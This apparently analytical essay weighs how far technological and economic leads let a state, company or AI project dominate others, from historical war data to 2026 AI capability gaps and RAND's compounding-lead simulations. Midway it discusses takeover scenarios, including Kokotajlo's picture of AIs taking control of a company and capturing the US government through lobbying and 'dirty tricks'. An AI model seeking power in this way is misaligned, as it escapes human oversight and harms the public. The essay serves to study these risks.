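Besides affecting battles and wars, which are over within a few years, a technology might change how large states can become. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, used the Seshat historical database to follow 373 societies in 35 parts of the world over almost 10,000 years. They recorded which of 46 military technologies each society used, including types of metal, armour, projectile and fortification.

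They wanted to know what makes military technology advance. One theory they tested has a simple formula:

dT/dt = kNT

Here *T* is the level of technology, *N* is the world's population and *k* is a constant. Twice as many people means twice as many possible inventors, and twice as many existing techniques means twice as much to build on. So if both double, technology advances four times as fast.

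World population predicted advances in military technology, as did having iron and cavalry and being close to the Silk Routes, which carried ideas across Eurasia. A state's own population, territory and administration played no major role. This fits the view that technological leads erode, because large states should have pulled ahead of small ones if techniques had stayed inside the states that invented them.

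Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues tested 17 possible causes of the growth of large, complex states in *Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity* (2022). The best explanation combined productive farming with military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. In their account, horse archers from the steppe threatened the farming societies to the south, which adopted cavalry themselves and formed larger states, partly because small ones could not survive.

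This is the best statistical evidence that military technology concentrates power, but it is not evidence about leads, because the researchers recorded whether a society had cavalry, not whether its neighbours lacked it. The great empires of Eurasia arose where most of their rivals had horses too. So a weapon can apparently result in fewer and larger states after everyone has it, because it raises the size a state needs to survive.

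The data are coarse. The researchers sampled each place once a century, so a lead of 20 or 30 years could begin and end without appearing in the data. They also recorded whether a society used a weapon on a significant scale, but not how many it had. Much of this research also depends on one database, Seshat. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a recent review of mathematical approaches to history, lists eight quantitative studies of how complex societies evolved, and six of them use Seshat. An error in the database could therefore affect most of the studies that seem to confirm one another.

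### Technology in 1500 and wealth today

Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) studied results over an even longer period in *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* They scored over 100 present-day countries on the technologies people there used in about 1500, before much contact with European explorers. The scores cover 24 technologies, such as muskets, steel, paper and ocean-going ships, plus farming methods. Each country's score runs from 0 to 1, with equal weight for farming, transport, communications, industry and war.

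Western Europe scored 0.94, China 0.88, and India and the Middle East about 0.70. Africa averaged 0.32 and the Americas 0.14. These scores fit much of the history of conquest. Around 1500, Europeans could conquer the Americas, where their lead was huge, but not the great Asian states, where it was small. The scores fit Africa less well, because its score was much closer to that of the Americas than to Europe's, yet most of it stayed independent until the late nineteenth century, largely because of malaria.

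A country with the highest possible score in 1500 would be expected to have about five times as much income per person in 2002 as one with the lowest. But the scores explain only 18% of the variation in income between countries. The largest exceptions are the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which had some of the lowest scores in 1500 and are now among the richest countries.

This is because European settlers replaced most of the people who lived there. Comin and his co-authors therefore recalculated each country's score based on where its present population's ancestors lived in 1500. The expected difference in income rose from 5-fold to 26-fold, and the adjusted scores explained half of the variation. Western Europe is about 13 times as rich as sub-Saharan Africa, and the difference between their adjusted scores is associated with a nearly 8-fold gap. Allowing for climate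 and access to the sea reduces the 26-fold difference to between 6-fold and 13-fold.

The adjustment makes sense for studying how knowledge passes from parents to children, but it changes what the result means for power. Australia counts as a success for European technology because Europeans took it. Indigenous Australians, whose technology the settlers' descendants did not inherit, have almost no weight in the adjusted score. So the factor of 26 partly reflects conquest, which anyone studying technological leads would want to explain.

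Comin and colleagues warn against assuming that old technology caused modern wealth, because something else, such as good institutions, could have caused both. They have one piece of evidence against such a shared cause. Countries that were unusually advanced in one sector, compared with their own average, tended to stay advanced in that sector. Skills that build on earlier skills can explain this pattern, but a cause that affects every sector equally can't.

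Technological advantages also faded over a long enough period. Technology in 1000 BC predicts technology in AD 1500 quite well, but it does not reliably predict income today. Income is also not the same as power, since Singapore is richer per person than China but could not defeat it in a war.

### Why the results seem to conflict

All of these findings can be true of one country. The United States in the 1960s was rich, and its population descended largely from people who had advanced technology in 1500, so Comin's data would record a success. In Vietnam it usually inflicted far more casualties than it suffered, so Beckley's data would probably record many successes. But it also had a highly mechanised army and lost the war, which Lyall and Wilson's data would record as a failure.

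The studies also differ in what they treat as technology. Lyall and Wilson count vehicles, which may be poorly suited to finding guerrillas. A finding that more tanks do not help against insurgents is weak evidence of whether cameras or software that might identify insurgents would help.

The technological gap between the two sides is small in many wars, especially wars between states. India and Pakistan, Iran and Iraq, and Israel and its Arab neighbours all bought weapons from a few major producers, and often had equipment of roughly the same generation. A study of such wars could find that technology hardly matters even if a large lead would be overwhelming, just as a study of people of similar height would find that height hardly matters in basketball. The gap is much larger in conflicts like Omdurman, but these are rarer, and many datasets leave them out because one side was not a recognised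 state.

Beckley points out that anything that makes one side likely to win also makes war less likely, since the other side can see it too. Suppose a much stronger state has 100 disputes with weaker ones. In 90 of them, the weaker state gives way. The other ten lead to war because the weaker state cares far more about the outcome or has mountains to hide in. The stronger state wins five of those wars. A researcher who looked only at the wars would conclude that strength made no difference, but the stronger state got what it wanted in 95 of the 100 disputes. Studies of nuclear threats similarly miss cases in which states give in before anyone threatens them.

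Biddle's coin-toss result and Arreguin-Toft's falling win rates for the stronger side probably understate how much an advantage helps, because they count only wars and leave out cases where weaker states gave way without fighting. Nobody has a good count of those cases, so we don't know how large the understatement is.

### What nobody has counted

Nearly all the studies of war measure whether an attack by the better-equipped side succeeds, and none measures how often a state with a lead attacks at all. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, for example, does not appear in a dataset of wars, because the United States did not use it to start one.

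To fill this gap, researchers would need to look at every pair of states that could reach each other, year by year, and record what one could do that the other could not. They would have to decide which state, if either, had a lead before looking at whether that state attacked, made threats, won concessions, sold the technology or did nothing.

Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, recorded when every state adopted each of 29 arms technologies between 1816 and 2023, from small arms and artillery to armed drones, and calculated an overall level of arms technology for each country. Researchers could compare two neighbours' levels in any year and see whether a wide gap was usually followed by war, concessions or neither. They could also use the data to help test whether governments with modern weapons are harder for their own people to overthrow.

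But a group can adopt a weapon without having enough of it or using it well, as Ngāpuhi found with their first muskets. The data also cover only members of what scholars call the international system, which for most of the nineteenth century meant mainly European and American states. The Māori tribes, the Khalifa's state in Sudan and most of the African kingdoms that Europeans conquered were not members. So the best new data on gaps in weapons leave out many of the widest gaps, along with any African or Pacific ruler who had a long lead in guns and did not use it against neighbours.

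## How long an AI lead would have to be

None of those studies shows how far ahead a state has to be before it can dominate everyone else. Kokotajlo tried to quantify this in his 2019 essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. In a soft takeoff, advanced AI arrives gradually, with many companies and countries making progress at once. Many people thought this ruled out a decisive strategic advantage, because one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

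Kokotajlo disagreed. He borrowed a forecast from Paul Christiano, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argued as follows:

1. In the industrial era, a state 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world.
2. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years will cover as much change as 30 years did then.
3. An AI project could plausibly get that far ahead.

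He concluded that, even in a soft takeoff, there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world, whether or not it tried.

On the third step, he argued that the leader could use whatever others published while keeping its own discoveries secret, so it would not have to out-invent everyone. He did not expect leaks and spying to become ten times as common, since people and institutions would be much the same as now. Britain had failed to stop its textile machines from reaching other countries, but he thought an entire economy was much leakier than one AI project.

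Kokotajlo imagined a leader that starts a year ahead and is still six months ahead midway through the takeoff. He wrote that those six months would equal 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, they equal 5 to 50 years. Five years is far short of the 30 he thought necessary.

### Could the Germany of 1939 have conquered the world of 1910?

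Kokotajlo's evidence for the 30 years was mostly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and the *Dreadnought* did the same to later fleets in 1906. He thought modern pilots in a dogfight against aircraft 30 years older would only have to worry about running out of ammunition. He also asked readers to imagine all of 1939 Germany sent back to 1910. He put Germany about 400 points above the rest of the world on the chess rating scale, which means a roughly 90% chance of winning.

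A reader replied that the German tanks would run out of fuel, because Germany in 1939 had small reserves and depended on foreign trade, and the factories and oil wells of 1910 could not have met its army's needs. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could conquer western Europe first and rebuild its economy in a year or two. After the reader described the shortages in more detail, Kokotajlo conceded that the reader might be right.

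The German army of 1940 would probably have taken Paris in 1910. In 1940 it took six weeks to beat a French army that had thousands of tanks, and the French army of 1910 had none. It would have been much less likely to beat the whole world, because the United States, an ocean away, produced nearly two-thirds of the world's oil in 1910. The more advanced an army's equipment is, the less it can rely on captured supplies. An AI developer far ahead of everyone else would have a similar weakness, since it would still need chips from Taiwan and the Dutch machines that make them.

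No state in the industrial era was ever 30 years ahead of all its rivals, so the evidence has to come from leads over single opponents. The Gulf War of 1991 fits Kokotajlo's figure, if Aschenbrenner is right about the size of the Coalition's lead. But the same reader pointed out that the United States had a comparable lead in Afghanistan in 2001, where most of the serious weapons were left over from the war with the Soviet Union, and it failed politically. Mateusz Bagiński of Convergence Analysis, a research group, offers a more extreme case. North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, is home to between a few dozen and a few hundred people with Stone Age technology, and outsiders have not imposed their will on them. This is weak evidence, as Bagiński partly admits, because nobody has much to gain from ruling the island.

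Thirty years is a reasonable guess at the lead an industrial state needed to crush another state's army, but it is a poor guide to what a state needs to govern a hostile population or disarm a country with nuclear weapons.

The second step also works only if everything speeds up together. The *Dreadnought* took a little over a year to build, which was quick. If AI made invention 100 times faster but shipyards only twice as fast, a similar ship would take about six months, and a lead of 0.3 years would end before the ship sailed. Software doesn't have to be manufactured after someone writes it, so short leads should matter most in hacking and other work that people do entirely on computers.

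### The same secrets buy less time

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in the third step, which as far as he could tell none of his critics had noticed. He had measured leads sometimes in secret ideas and sometimes in years, but a lead can grow by one measure while shrinking by the other.

Suppose every project gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ones, so a rival needs three years to catch up. If everyone then innovates ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and needs only 0.3 years. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas. Kokotajlo thought this would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

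If all projects kept all their ideas secret, the leader would at least stay the same amount of time ahead. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind. In reality, projects learn a great deal from public research. If the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public sources, most of its acceleration comes from ideas that speed up its rivals equally.

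To see how large this effect can be, suppose the leader has 800 ideas and doubles its stock every year, while its rival has 100, the number the leader had three years ago. From now on, the rival gets every public idea but discovers nothing itself. The table gives the leader's advantage in ideas and in time, where the advantage in time is how long ago the leader had as many ideas as the rival currently has.

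| | Leader finds 10% itself: ideas ahead | Time ahead | Leader finds 30% itself: ideas ahead | Time ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 700 | 3 years | 700 | 3 years |
| After 1 year | 780 | 12 months | 940 | 15 months |
| After 3 years | 1,260 | 4 months | 2,380 | 8 months |
| Long run | still growing | 2 months | still growing | 6 months |

In general, a leader that finds a share *s* of its new ideas itself ends up ahead by

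log₂(1 / (1 − *s*))

doubling times. That is 0.15 of a doubling time for 10% and 0.51 for 30%, so tripling the share more than triples the lead.

Kokotajlo withdrew the original argument but still guessed that it would probably be enough for one company to be making 30% of the important progress when a takeoff lasting several years began. This may overestimate the leader's chances. If technology doubled roughly every 30 years in the industrial era, his 30-year lead was one doubling, and by the formula a leader has to find half of its new ideas itself to stay that far ahead. The example also favours the leader because a real rival would make discoveries of its own.

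Another reader asked whether power might depend on how many extra ideas the leader has rather than how many years ahead it is, in which case the leader in the table is getting stronger. Kokotajlo thought this was possible and suggested checking whether the number of years needed for a decisive advantage had fallen in the past as the pace of invention rose. But in the 10% case, the rival goes from an eighth of the leader's ideas to 80% within three years. An army with 80% of its enemy's technology is usually in a much better position than one with an eighth, even if it lacks more individual technologies.

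Secrecy may also become more effective. If research speeds up tenfold and spies do not, more discoveries will happen between leaks. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive advantage more likely with AI than in earlier periods of fast progress, but he was not sure it would outweigh the automatic shortening of leads.

### Countries and companies

Christiano accepted more of the argument than Kokotajlo had expected. He agreed that a major world power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time if progress accelerated. He did not think a company could do it.

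The corrected model gives a good reason for this distinction. A company learns from its competitors' papers, products and former employees, so it probably finds only a small share of its new ideas itself. A country's share could be much higher, because it can contain most of the leading companies, and ideas that spread quickly among them may reach foreign rivals more slowly. A country also has an army, while a company would have to build one in a state that already has its own.

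Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying and activism, with better technology and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than fighting the United States. He usually assumed that AIs had already taken control of the company. This is close to his argument about the conquistadors, in which a small force wins by gathering allies.

The East India Company is a precedent for a company taking over states, but it took more than forty years and relied mostly on war. The 30-year figure is about winning wars, so it would be very little help in estimating the lead a company would need to take over a government by lobbying.

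### The leads of 2026

Two gaps between AI developers are fairly easy to measure. The first is between closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index of ability. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. On average, that date was four months earlier. Under a stricter test, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap was six months. Epoch AI had found an average gap of three months for 2023 to October 2025, so the lead had not been shrinking.

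The true gap may be larger. Developers of open models seem to train harder for public tests, and closed companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. Some of that difference might come from faults at the outside companies researchers use to run the open models.

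The second gap is between the United States and China. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index was American, and Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models were on average seven months behind. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months and was widest in early 2024, before any Chinese model had matched GPT-4. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested China's DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. This gap largely overlaps with the first, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed.

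Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, described the gap between the two countries as effectively closed, with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). But a small difference in scores can represent months of work. The eight points between the best closed and open models on Epoch AI's index were about 5% of the top score, yet the open models took at least four months to make them up.

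Leads in hacking are of similar length. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the best open model was four to seven months behind the closed ones, compared with six to ten months in its earlier tests. In October, Epoch AI estimated that a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. GLM-5.3 could still do harm. In another Epoch AI test, it used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks for about $1,000 each.

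In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations to help them secure their software, because it considered the model's hacking skills so dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. It found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

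The lead over the nearest rival was smaller than the seven-month lead over the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead of the trend, so the gap between the two companies was closer to four months.

It is also unclear how far ahead Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than usual in April and 262% more in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, a very thoroughly checked program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. In terms of the four claims, Anthropic had a real advantage, at least in writing attacks, and used it mainly to help other organisations defend themselves.

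### What seven months is worth

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, offers one way to turn these months into a difference in ability. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. On METR's original chart, time horizons doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

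At that rate, China's average lag of seven months is 7 / 4 = 1.75 doublings, or a factor of about 3.4 (2^1.75). If the leader's model could do tasks of 24 hours, or three working days, its rival's could do tasks of about 7 hours, or just under one working day. The rival's model would be at 12 hours with a lag of four months, the smallest in Epoch AI's data, and at about two hours with a lag of 14 months, the largest.

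A threefold difference doesn't make the leader three times as powerful, because the rival could run more copies of its model, divide a long task into shorter ones, or have people check the work more often. The calculation also assumes that the gap in months is the same on Epoch AI's index as on METR's tasks. The two measures use different tests, and open models may do worse on METR's than their scores on public tests suggest.

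METR's tasks also favour work that a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that real work is much messier. By his account, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time inside the company grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. If he is right, a seven-month lead gives less than a threefold advantage in practice.

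In Kokotajlo's terms, a seven-month lead equals a 30-year one only if progress is about 50 times as fast as it was in the industrial era. Nobody has measured a speedup close to that. METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about 1.9 times its earlier pace, and that roughly 80% of the increase came from using AI. The estimate compares Anthropic's pace with its own in 2024 and 2025, and covers only AI research. Progress in weapons, factories and medicine has not sped up as much.

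If every developer doubled its pace in this way, the seven-month gap would shrink to three and a half months, even though the difference in what they knew stayed the same. A leader that sped up alone would pull further ahead.

The leaders may already be further ahead than the public figures show. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies have stronger models than the ones they release, and that the recent acceleration is visible only when these are counted. But rivals can have unreleased models too, so a company or country that seems seven months ahead might be two months ahead or more than a year, and its lead could end before it found out how large the lead was.

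## Whether an AI lead could grow instead of eroding

A seven-month lead in AI is short, but it could turn into a much bigger advantage if it made the leading country's economy grow faster than everyone else's. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, which he describes as speculative, Tom Davidson suggests that a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without attacking anybody or breaking any international norms.

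### Growth that speeds up

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays the same multiple of the smaller. Davidson thinks AGI could change this because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would do more work and produce more output to spend. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. He illustrates this with the equation

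Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here *Y₀* is a country's starting output, *t* is time, and *k* is a constant that sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate.

Suppose *k* is 0.01, time is in years, and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
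| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The leader starts out growing at 2% a year and reaches 10% by year 40, when the follower is still growing at less than 2%. In year 50 the leader's output would become infinite, which is impossible, so the equation can only describe the years before a shortage of energy or materials limits growth. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for infinity. It heads for infinity only if the time needed to complete each feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero, and a robot factory presumably always needs some time to build another one.

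Davidson's argument doesn't need infinite growth, though. At today's growth rate of about 3%, a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is 14 years ahead of it. If the leader stays 14 years ahead until output is doubling every two years, it will be seven doublings ahead, and its economy will be 128 times as large. The assumption that it stays 14 years ahead is the argument's weak point, because its lead in time shrinks if followers can use its discoveries.

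### Trade, supply chains and copying

One of the four objections Davidson considers is that the leader's rivals could trade with one another. Countries that trade freely grow more or less as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the other three-quarters traded with one another, they would outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks America could pass half if AI raised its share as much as he believes industry once raised Britain's, or if it formed a bloc with its allies. By his rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of the world's output, so the bloc would lose its majority if Australia left.

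No country is self-sufficient either. Without ASML's machines, for example, America would have to work out how to make them itself before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. But if the leader still had more than half of what remained, it could outgrow the others. At very high growth rates, it would soon make up its losses. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawing to get better terms.

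The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that technology spreads to rivals. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies that already existed. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 AI model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of how its performance rose with the computing power it used. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of any model they can buy access to, and they can buy a robot and take it apart.

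A leader can overcome the first two obstacles by accepting lower output for a while. To stop diffusion, its government would have to keep its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. Each company gains from those sales, but the whole country ends up with a smaller share of future world output. The pressure to sell would be strong because American companies might have the best AI, but most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. Davidson expects American companies to compete to advise, say, German manufacturers, who would then build the new robots in Germany and use them to build the next generation there.

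He concludes that a country could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc extending today's export controls on chips. A small group that had seized power might also try to prevent copying, using obedient AI to control what companies sold.

How fast rivals could copy the leader's technology depends on their AI. Human engineers would need about as long as they do now to work out how a foreign robot was made, and the design might be obsolete by then. Engineers with AI only slightly worse than the leader's could copy it much faster.

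The last objection is that outgrowing the world sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 people out of 100 form a bloc and leave 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government can stop part of its own economy from splitting off. The first reply seems weaker, since allies that share an ideology have often quarrelled over trade.

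Even a leader that outgrew every other country would eventually reach the limits of technology, and the others could then catch up. The leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody yet owns. Most of these are in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might therefore keep that share permanently by claiming 90% of the solar system. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% could take much more than 60%, because the others would see what they stood to lose.

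### What one company would have to do

Davidson thinks a single company could conceivably outgrow the world too, though he considers it unlikely. It would first need to monopolize the best AI, perhaps by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. AI can't produce much without machines to direct, so the company would also need to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before a competitor caught up.

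The world has roughly $400 trillion of factories, buildings and equipment. If the company had acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and had nine months left, its capital would have to double every month to exceed that, reaching $512 trillion (2⁹). Davidson originally expected capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided he should have assumed the much better AI that might follow a burst of automated research, which makes faster doubling more plausible. But the example leaves out any growth in the rest of the world's capital during those nine months.

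A company could refuse sales that helped its rivals more easily than a country could, because it would only have to control its own business. Its own government would be a bigger problem, because the government would see a private firm acquiring enough industry to build an army.

### The RAND model of compounding leads

The economist Tobias Sytsma models the same question in more detail in his RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (February 2026). He defines this advantage as a situation in which an early lead reinforces itself, so that incomes keep diverging and the follower can't realistically restore the balance. He stresses that this is a capacity for dominance and doesn't imply an intent to dominate.

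There are two blocs, a leader and a follower, and four gaps between them:

- Technology (Δx) is how productive each bloc's methods and AI are.
- Deployment (Δz) is how widely each bloc uses AI in its economy.
- Hardware (Δh) covers chips, data centres and electricity, which limit how much AI a bloc can run.
- Capital (Δκ) is the amount of other equipment and buildings per worker.

Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so 0 means equality and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The income gap is

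Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

where α, capital's share of income, is 0.3. Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good and its use of AI gives it twice as much effective labour, but both blocs have the same capital per worker. The leader's income per person is then about 2.6 times the follower's. If investors respond by building more factories in the leading bloc, the ratio rises to 4.

Whether the gaps grow depends on how strongly they feed one another. Using AI widely produces experience and data that improve the technology, at a rate β, and better technology leads to wider use, at a rate ρ. Meanwhile copying closes the technology gap at its own rate, λx, and the follower's adoption of AI closes the deployment gap at a rate λz. When hardware is plentiful, the lead compounds if

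βρ > λxλz

For example, if the technology gap would close by 14% a year on its own and the deployment gap by 20%, the right-hand side is 0.028. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.2, the product is 0.04 and the lead grows, even though each gap would close without the other. Sytsma calls this loop a flywheel.

The lead can grow in two other ways. When hardware is scarce, the richer bloc can spend its extra income on chips and data centres, which lets it use more AI, learn more from it and become richer still. The lead can also grow if there is an intelligence explosion, which in the model means that the technology gap widens by itself.

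### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, choosing most of the rates at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a head start lasting 3 to 24 months. He counted how often the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income. A leader with that much income that invested a tenth of it in hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower's whole economy produced in ten.

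| Length of head start | Hundredfold gap, capital adjusts quickly | Hundredfold gap, capital adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In 20 to 24% of runs, the follower was on course to catch up. In the rest, the lead was growing but still averaged only about 30% after 20 years.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) included an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the flywheel alone drove two. RAND's online summary gives a median time of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

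These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. They are not probabilities, and he doesn't present them as forecasts. He let the technology gap's own growth rate vary from −0.30, meaning that the gap closes, to +0.50, so about five runs in eight, or roughly 2,500, had an intelligence explosion built in. Of those, 78% reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the other 1,500 or so.

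The upper limit of +0.50 comes from a short calculation. AI software has recently been improving at about 1.4 a year in logarithms, which means doubling every six months. Sytsma assumes that automated research would make the leader's progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the extra speed survives copying:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

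But this is a fixed amount added to the gap each year, and in the model he multiplies the existing gap by it, which makes the gap grow faster the larger it gets. The calculation therefore supports a lead that widens steadily, but not the self-reinforcing lead that nearly all the hundredfold cases depend on.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial," the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. In "ecosystem containment," the follower limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap.

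| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

With an intelligence explosion, strong denial worked about 25% of the time if the follower acted early, roughly twice as often as when it acted at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This conclusion fits the intelligence explosion cases better than the others, where strong denial worked about equally well at any fairly early point and three times as often as weak denial.

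It is also unclear how a follower would carry out such a policy. China can restrict rare earth exports, but a country with a fifth of its rival's income would usually find it harder than its rival to cut off supplies.

### Why Britain's lead did not compound

Davidson's equation does not fit the nineteenth century. China's economy was about six times the size of Britain's in 1820, so with the same *k* it should have grown six times as fast, but Britain's grew faster. Davidson could fairly reply that his equation is meant for a world with AGI. A nineteenth-century Lancashire mill owner could use profits to buy more machines, but each machine needed workers, and a population takes decades to double.

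Davidson and Sytsma remove this limit by assuming that AI can replace human labour. Sytsma shows that a lead can still compound if AI replaces people only imperfectly, but in that case differences in AI use affect income less while people still do much of the work. If some essential jobs always need people, growth could slow long before the leader is 100 times as rich.

The need for workers also helped the more populous United States overtake Britain. If AI did all the work, the number of chips and robots would matter more than the number of people. That change wouldn't necessarily favour the leader. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the American and Chinese economies. In the simulation, the United States keeps a stable lead while AI assists human workers. When AI produces goods and services independently, China may narrow the gap or even overtake, because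 the number and ability of AI agents then matter most. To do so, China would need to run enough agents, which chip controls make harder.

Britain also failed to keep its machines secret, and its investors helped a rival grow by lending American railways some of the income that could have widened Britain's lead. In Sytsma's model, the follower closes the same percentage of the gap each year, however large the gap is. Gerschenkron's advantage of backwardness implies that countries far behind have more to copy and may close a larger percentage. Sytsma accepts that if the model allowed for this, a lead that otherwise grows without limit could level off, though possibly at a very high level.

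*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on restraint in AI development, models copying more simply. The follower does its own research and closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month by copying. Suppose the leader's research adds 10 points a month more than the follower's, and copying closes 5% of the gap each month. The gap stops growing at 200 points, because copying then gives the follower an extra 10 points a month. For the lead to keep growing, the leader's research has to keep speeding up relative to the follower's.

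But Britain's lead did not erode everywhere. ChatGDP's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, a blog post on AI and poor countries, estimates that Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. Germany and the United States, unlike Mali, had the skills and money to adopt British methods quickly. The post cites research by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri on 25 technologies in 139 countries, which found that new technologies now reach poor countries sooner than before, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people use them has grown.

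ChatGDP predicts that AI will widen such gaps because a business automates only when a machine is cheaper than a worker. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where a worker costs $65,000, but not in Malawi's capital, where a worker costs $2,000. In the post's model, if machines are ten times as expensive relative to labour in the poorer country and their cost halves every three years, that country automates about ten years later (3 × log₂10 ≈ 10). In the main scenario, richer economies take 15 years to automate fully and reach growth of 18% a year. With a ten-year delay, average incomes in developing countries end up at about a fifth of what they would have been without it.

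So copying can protect the world from domination even if most countries fall further behind, because one or two rivals that keep up are enough to stop a leader from outgrowing everyone.

The compounding also has to continue for years without interference. Davidson leaves out military responses, and Sytsma leaves out alliances and force. But rivals might sabotage the leader's progress, and a nuclear power could stay hard to coerce however poor it became. The American economy is already more than ten times the size of Russia's, and the United States still cannot force Russia to accept its terms.

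### Slow growth and fast research

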